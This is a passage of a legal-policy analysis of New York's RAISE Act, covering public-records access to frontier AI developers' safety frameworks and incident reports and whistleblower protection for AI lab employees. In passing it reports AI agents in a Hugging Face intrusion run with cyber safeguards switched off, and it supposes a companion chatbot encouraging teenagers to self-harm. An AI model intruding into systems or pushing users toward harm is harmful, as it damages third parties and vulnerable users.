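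Insurers failed to meet the test in *Markowitz v Serio* (2008). They had reported to the state Insurance Department (now part of DFS) how many policies they wrote and cancelled in each ZIP code. The state used this data to look for discrimination against particular neighbourhoods. The insurers said competitors could exploit the figures, but the court ordered the reports released because a company needs "specific, persuasive evidence" of injury rather than speculation.

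A company may find it easier to claim that the information is a trade secret. In 2016 an appeals court in Albany held that trade secrets are exempt from disclosure without proof of competitive injury. The company still has to show that the information qualifies, and New York courts generally consider how widely it is known, how carefully the company protects it, and how valuable it is to competitors.

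A reporter could also cite *Encore* to argue that developers hold their unredacted frameworks for the state, which would make them state records. The college in that case did not hold the textbook list itself, but the court treated the list as a state record because a corporation running campus services held it for the college. The argument would probably fail for a framework, since a developer writes and uses it for its own business.

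### Asking the state to keep a filing private

When a company submits information that the law requires, it can ask the agency in writing, with reasons, to withhold the information as a trade secret or because its release would cause competitive injury. The agency must then store the information separately. If someone later requests it, the agency must tell the company and let it defend the exemption, and the company must prove that the exemption applies.

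In its *Request for Information Regarding Buy Now Pay Later Activities*, DFS invited lenders and others who replied to mark the parts they wanted withheld. It expected to notify them of any FOIL request and to assert every exemption that applied. DIGIT is part of DFS, so developers can probably expect similar treatment.

### Which documents the state will have

| Document | What the public sees | Could FOIL provide the rest? |
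|---|---|---|
| Framework or transparency report | A version on the developer's website, possibly redacted | Only if a state office obtains the original, and then subject to the ordinary exemptions |
| Critical safety incident report | Anonymised, combined information in DIGIT's annual report from 2028 | No, because the Act exempts it |
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Nothing that the Act requires | Probably not |
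| Report that DIGIT passes to another agency | Nothing that the Act requires | Not under New York law |
| Large developer's disclosure statement | The developer's name on a public list | Probably, apart from private details |

Companies that only license or build on another company's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that buys access to a frontier model will therefore have no framework for patients to request.

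Developers must explain their redactions, but the explanations could vary widely in detail. A useful note might read, "We removed two paragraphs on how our filters detect questions about pathogens, to protect public safety." Another company could write only "removed for public safety" and argue that any more detail would help an attacker. A reader who doubted that claim could complain to the Attorney General but could not sue.

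The Act exempts incident reports completely, so DIGIT could refuse to release even the date of an incident. The exemption seems to cover reports from the public too, because they arrive through the same system. It does not cover disclosure statements. A private developer's statement lists its larger owners, so a request for it might reveal investors the company has never announced, although the personal privacy exemption could protect some individuals.

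### A citation to the wrong section?

The Act's exemption for quarterly summaries appears to cite the wrong section. Section 1422(6) exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the requirement for developers to send these summaries is in section 1422. Public.Law's copy still had this wording in October 2026. The reference is probably left over from California's SB 53, which puts the equivalent duty in its transparency section.

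A requester could argue that the clause exempts nothing. FOIL requires a statute to exempt a record "specifically", and section 1421 does not require anyone to send the state a report on internal use.

DIGIT would have the better argument. In *Capital Newspapers v Burns* (1986), the Court of Appeals looked for clear legislative intent to keep the records confidential. The RAISE Act has developers submit the summaries "confidentially" and requires DIGIT to limit access to them. The citation also makes sense if it applies to the assessments rather than the report, because developers will carry out those assessments under the frameworks that section 1421 requires.

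The clause on sharing has a similar flaw. It exempts "any report" that DIGIT passes to another government body, but the sentence before it distinguishes reports from summaries, so the exemption might not cover summaries. A court would probably exempt them too, because another part of the section calls them reports. Even if a requester won on either point, the ordinary exemptions would still protect many of the details.

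### How an unredacted framework could reach the state

The December 2025 text, in the New York State Senate's version of S6953-B, let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted safety protocol and had no FOIL clause. FOIL's ordinary exemptions would therefore have applied to anything the office held, including incident reports, so the March amendment reduced the public's access too.

The Attorney General can still subpoena the unredacted original during an investigation. DIGIT could also adopt a rule requiring developers to send it their unredacted frameworks. The Act's permission to redact would not apply, because it covers documents a developer "publishes," and sending one privately to DIGIT is not publishing it.

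A DIGIT rule would create a new problem because the Act's FOIL exemptions do not mention frameworks. FOIL refers to exemptions made by statute, so DIGIT probably could not create one by regulation. It would have to argue for withholding each passage under FOIL's ordinary exemptions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose DIGIT adopts such a rule and a large developer files its full framework, asking DFS to keep it confidential. The published version has four redactions in its sections on biological weapons and security. According to the New York Department of Financial Services' *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, a reporter can request the missing text from DFS through an online form or by writing to the records access officer by email or post.

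DFS has five business days to grant the request, refuse it, or acknowledge it and estimate when it will decide. If DFS notifies the developer on the fifth day, the company has ten business days to defend its redactions, and DFS then has seven to rule. Whoever loses has seven business days to appeal within the department, which has ten more to decide. If everyone uses all the time allowed, this takes 39 business days, or nearly eight weeks. If the developer loses the appeal, it has 15 days to go to court, and DFS must keep the text private in the meantime.

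The four redactions would probably have different outcomes:

- **The test tasks.** DFS could withhold them because they could help someone build a weapon. They may also be a trade secret if they were expensive to write.
- **The score that triggers stronger safeguards.** A competitor would save little by learning that the threshold is 50%, especially if other developers publish theirs. The number would not help an attacker much either.
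- **The time outside testers had with the model.** If they had only 12 hours, the developer might be embarrassed, but embarrassment is not competitive injury.
- **The controls on the servers that hold the model weights.** The technology exemption fits these closely.

The reporter would therefore have a good chance of getting the threshold and the testing time. Those two redactions might also violate the RAISE Act, which allows only necessary redactions, so her request could give the Attorney General a lead.

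Without the rule, DFS could end a request by replying that it does not have the document, because FOIL does not require an agency to obtain records it lacks.

If the Attorney General had subpoenaed the framework, the reporter could ask that office instead. The office could refuse while release would interfere with its investigation. In *Lesher v Hynes* (2012), the Court of Appeals explained that this exemption typically ends once the investigation and any court case are over. The same arguments about the four redactions would then apply. A lawsuit might reveal more than a FOIL request, because a New York court must find good cause before sealing its records. The Exxon trial made public some internal notes that shareholders had never seen.

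### The case for secrecy

Details of a biological weapons test or a security system can help the people those measures are meant to stop. FOIL increases this risk because an agency cannot refuse a request just because it distrusts the person asking, and a document released to one person can reach everyone.

Secrecy may also make developers more candid. If a company's staff expected their doubts to become public, they might assess internal-use risk less often or describe the results more vaguely. DIGIT would then learn less about models that nobody outside the company can examine.

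### The case for openness

The Legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's text of S8828 support disclosure. They state that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust" and that some developers do not give the public enough information. Disclosure might also let outside scientists notice a flawed test that a small DIGIT staff had missed.

Complete secrecy also protects DIGIT from scrutiny. If it received an alarming report and did nothing, the public might never find out. The annual report is a weak check because DIGIT writes it and presents the incidents in aggregate. DIGIT may also consider a developer's trade secrets when deciding whether to share a report, so a company could cite them to argue against sending one to the Attorney General.

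There are strong arguments for keeping test questions and security controls secret, but much weaker ones for withholding the date of an incident, the number of people hurt or whether outside testers took part. A better rule would require DIGIT to publish those facts after a delay, perhaps six months, and keep the technical details confidential.

DIGIT may be able to use its rulemaking power, without a new law, to require developers to publish a short account of each incident. It might also be able to publish incident reports itself, because a FOIL exemption generally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The duty to limit access applies only to the internal-use summaries. But developers would probably object that the Legislature meant to keep the reports private.

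### Sharing reports between states

Regulators in other states could see the reports even if the public cannot, for example through the financial regulators' platform Narayan suggests. He points out that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were instances of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards against high-risk cyber activity for the test.

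The Act already lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not seem limited to New York. DIGIT will often hear of an incident before California does because New York's deadline is shorter. It could warn California within days, and Illinois could ask its auditors to check whether the developer had fixed the problem.

A secure platform would protect the reports from hackers, but it would not settle which public records law applied. The RAISE Act exempts a shared report only from New York's FOIL, so another state could have to release its copy under its own law. The developer would probably object to DIGIT sending reports to any state with weaker protections. DIGIT could ask for a written confidentiality agreement, but an agreement cannot normally override a state's public records law. Letting officials read a report on the platform without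 downloading it might be safer, though some states might still treat the report as a public record.

New York would have the same problem with reports it received. The Act exempts reports people submit to DIGIT under section 1422 and reports DIGIT sends out, but it does not mention reports from other states. If California sent DIGIT an incident report, DIGIT would have to rely on FOIL's ordinary exemptions to withhold it. The Legislature could fix this by extending the exemption to reports from other governments.

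## Is an AI lab employee who reports a danger protected in New York?

The state will keep most developers' filings confidential, so the Attorney General may learn of a skipped safety test only if an employee reports it. In many situations, New York protects employees who do. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so the protection comes from section 740 of the Labor Law, which applies to private employers of every kind.

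### The clause the RAISE Act lost

The first version of the RAISE Act bill banned retaliation, but neither the text Hochul signed in December 2025 nor the March 2026 replacement does. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker in the National Law Review, lists a ban among the Act's provisions, probably because the firm worked from an earlier draft.

That first version, which the New York State Senate published as A6453, would have prohibited a large developer from retaliating against an employee who told the company or the Attorney General about a risk of "critical harm". The harm had to be on the same scale as in the December text. The protection would have applied even if the company was obeying the law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the risk was unreasonable or substantial. The clause treated corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers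 as employees. The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee who faced retaliation, paid to that employee.

The clause would also have barred developers from preventing such a report, a ban that would probably have covered confidentiality agreements. Section 740 is weaker because it does not mention confidentiality agreements and protects a report about lawful conduct only if the danger meets a test that judges have read narrowly. Legislators may still have thought that it made the clause unnecessary.

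### Who can use section 740, and for what

Section 740 dates from 1984 and was hard to use for most of its history because employees had to prove that their employer had actually broken the law and that the violation endangered the public. Hochul signed an amendment in October 2021 that took effect on 26 January 2022, according to Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021). Employees now need only a reasonable belief that their employer has broken the law or is endangering the public. The amendment also extended the law to former employees and independent contractors, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

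Under the current text, published by FindLaw, the worker must reasonably believe that the employer's conduct either violates a "law, rule or regulation" or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An employer may not punish a worker for disclosing such conduct to a supervisor or a public body, for giving evidence to an official inquiry into it, or for refusing to take part. Safety researchers can use the section even if finding problems is their job.

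The Attorney General, DIGIT, Congress and the New York City Council are all public bodies. An employee who leaked documents to a reporter, as Frances Haugen did with Meta's research, could not rely on the disclosure provision, because a newspaper is not a public body.

The section also seems to leave out some of the people best placed to notice a problem. It covers a freelance tester whom a developer hires directly, but it protects reports about the conduct of "the employer". If an outside testing company fired an employee for reporting the developer, in order to keep the developer as a client, that employee might have no claim. The dropped clause would probably have covered them, because it also applied to a large developer's contractors.

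The worker does not have to prove an actual violation. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty LLC* (2024), a hotel front desk agent complained about a blocked fire exit, windows without safety bars and construction work without permits, and the hotel later fired him. He could not prove a violation, so he would have lost under the old law. The Appellate Division, First Department, applied the amendment retroactively and let his claim continue.

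### Telling the employer first

A worker who goes to a public body must first make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. There are five exceptions:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the conduct;
- the conduct could endanger the welfare of a minor;
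- the worker reasonably believes that reporting it internally would lead to physical harm;
- the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The last exception could matter most at an AI lab. If senior managers decided to skip a test to meet a release date, an engineer would have good reason to think they already knew about the danger. The third exception could help someone who found that a companion chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

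A worker has two years after the retaliation to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate the worker or pay future wages instead. It can also order the employer to pay lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include company shares, as well as legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. The employer wins if it shows that it acted for some other reason, and a worker who brings a baseless claim may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

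### How judges read "substantial and specific danger"

An employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law has to rely on the second condition. Two cases about illness at work show that whether it is met depends heavily on the circumstances.

In June 2020 Sean Lawlor complained that his employer let a visitor into the workplace without a mask or social distancing, and he lost his job. In *Lawlor v Wymbs, Inc* (2023), the Appellate Division, First Department let his claim proceed, holding that the danger was hardly "mere speculation" early in the pandemic, before vaccines were available.

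Nicole Cueto complained in January 2024 that her manager was coughing at work without a mask, and her employer fired her about two weeks later. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), Justice Paul Goetz of the New York Supreme Court dismissed her claim because the danger was too speculative. He found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that the 2021 amendment had widened the meaning of a danger to the public, so the older, narrower decisions remain relevant.

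Those decisions require a danger to the public at large. In 2023 a federal judge in the Southern District of New York applied that rule to a worker who alleged a single battery at work. He dismissed the claim and added that the amended wording would not have changed the result.

The violation condition is now easier to meet. In May 2026 a New York judge allowed a claim by an employee who said he lost his job after complaining that someone had spiked a female colleague's drink, according to Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2026). He would probably have lost under the old law because only one person was in danger.

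An AI safety report would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A catastrophic risk threatens the public at large by definition, but an employer would call it speculative because nobody has been hurt, and could add that the harm depends on a criminal choosing to misuse the model. In response, the employee could cite *Lawlor*, where the danger depended on the visitor being infected and the court did not ask for proof that he was.

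Protection would probably depend on how specific the report is. "Our new model scored above the company's own threshold for biological weapons skills, and we release it on Friday without the safeguards" describes a specific danger. A general warning would be less likely to qualify. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the City Council in October that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to Boston 25 News. Even if he is right, a judge applying *Cueto* would probably want to know which model and which practice created the danger.

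### An engineer in New York reports a skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model in February 2027 without the outside test for biological weapons risks that it promised in its framework. An engineer in its Manhattan office raises this with her manager on 8 February, and he tells her there was no time. She reports it to the Attorney General on 22 February. The company fires her on 15 March.

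Her claim looks strong. She works in New York and reported to a public body. She told her manager first, and his answer suggested the company would not fix the problem. She also reasonably believed the company had broken the law, because the RAISE Act requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

Whether skipping the test violated a law depends on when it happened. Justice Goetz held that breaking an internal company policy is not a violation of a "law, rule or regulation". Under New York law, a published safety framework is only a company policy until the end of 2026, although the engineer could argue that skipping the test broke California's similar rule in SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the same lapse violates a New York statute. The RAISE Act therefore expands whistleblower protection at large developers, even though it never mentions whistleblowers.

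If another team had run the test under a different name, she would still have a claim as long as her belief was reasonable. If the framework promised only to "consider" outside testing, she would struggle to show that she reasonably believed the company broke the law, and would need to prove a substantial and specific danger instead. A vague framework therefore weakens the employee's position as well as the Attorney General's. An employee of a smaller frontier developer would face the same difficulty, because smaller developers have no legal duty to publish or follow a framework. She could still report a false safety claim, because the Act's ban on misleading statements covers smaller developers too.

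The company would probably say it fired her for poor performance or for copying confidential files. Losing her job three weeks after her report would help her case, but she would have to show that the company knew or suspected she had made it. She would have until 15 March 2029 to sue.

### Her colleague in San Francisco

A colleague in the San Francisco office sends the Attorney General the same report and also loses his job. The Attorney General can use his information just as easily, because the company offers the model in New York, but the colleague's protection is much less certain.

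Section 740 does not specify where an employee must work. It lets a worker sue in the county where the employer has its principal place of business, but that rule does not determine whom the law protects. New York courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the Legislature clearly provided otherwise. If managers in California supervised and fired a worker there, he would probably have no claim. He would have a better argument if an executive in New York decided to fire him.

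California's SB 53 has whistleblower provisions that are stronger than section 740 in some ways and narrower in others. A frontier developer cannot use a contract to stop a protected employee from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these provisions protect only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas section 740 also covers others, such as an accountant at an AI company. They also apply only to reports made to certain recipients, including federal authorities, certain people inside the company and "the Attorney General", which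 in a California statute almost certainly means California's.

The colleague would therefore be safer if he also reported to California's Attorney General, who could sue over the same skipped test under SB 53. If he wrote only to New York, he could try California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to government agencies.

A proposed federal law would remove much of this difference. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law, security vulnerabilities or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It was still pending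 in early November.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

AI companies usually require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI later said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms against most former employees.

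Section 740 does not cancel such agreements, but it prohibits an employer from threatening or penalising a worker for a protected report. A company that threatened to sue the Manhattan engineer for breach of contract might be violating the section. Courts are also often unwilling to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime or other violation to the authorities. Even so, an employee who has signed a strict agreement may be reluctant to test these protections.

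The law on trade secrets is clearer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret laws for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies in every state, so it would protect both engineers. It would cover test results sent to the Attorney General in confidence, but not the same results posted online.

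The immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law might not qualify, even if section 740 protected her job. It also does not excuse unlawful access to files. An engineer who sends the test schedule she used at work is in a much better position than one who breaks into a restricted folder or downloads thousands of unrelated documents.

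### The Attorney General's invitation

James did not name a company or an investigation in her alert to AI workers on 17 September 2026. Workers can file complaints anonymously through her office's portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In the alert, she referred to the RAISE Act, the SHIELD Act, and laws on privacy, hacking and fraud.

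James's request for information about "dangerous and potentially illegal activity", as quoted by Legal 500, is broader than what the law protects. A worker could reasonably read it as covering any serious safety concern, including one that a judge would consider too speculative under section 740. The office could fix this by explaining on the portal which reports the law protects and when a worker must tell a supervisor first.

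A worker who complains anonymously may still be the obvious suspect if they first raised the problem internally, as section 740 usually requires. If the company retaliates, the worker has to prove that it knew or guessed who had complained. An anonymous complaint is also less useful to the office if its lawyers cannot ask follow-up questions.

The alert may still have changed how companies behave. A law firm's note on Mondaq advised AI companies to train managers on retaliation, audit their internal reporting channels and consider whether they need to start preserving documents. Better internal channels could help companies resolve some problems without a report to the state.

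### A share of the fines

Section 740 compensates a worker for retaliation but does not reward a useful report. The New York City Council is considering such rewards under the city's own AI rules. Speaker Julie Menin described the plan as a pilot of the country's first incentive programme for AI whistleblowers, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. All 51 members considered it, along with other AI bills, at a hearing on 5 October 2026.

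Under the proposal, members of the public could report violations to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and receive 25% of any money the city recovered as a result, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Under a separate bill, the city's whistleblower law would also protect employees and some contractors who report a practice involving AI, if they have good reason to think it seriously and specifically threatens the public's health or safety. As of early October, the Council had passed neither bill.

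The reward might be small. Another bill in the package would set penalties of up to $25,000 per instance for deploying certain AI models without outside validation and a way for a human to shut them down. A person whose report led to one maximum penalty would receive a quarter of it, $6,250, which would hardly persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career. The same share of a $1 million RAISE Act penalty would be $250,000, but the city cannot give away the state's penalties, so the Legislature would have to create that reward.

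Rewards can attract weak complaints, and the Attorney General's new unit has few specialists to sort them. Rewards can also tempt an employee to delay reporting until a violation grows. Those risks seem manageable if the state pays only when it recovers a penalty and reduces the award for anyone who delayed. For an employee who expects never to work at another leading lab, a reward may be worth more than the right to return to the old job.
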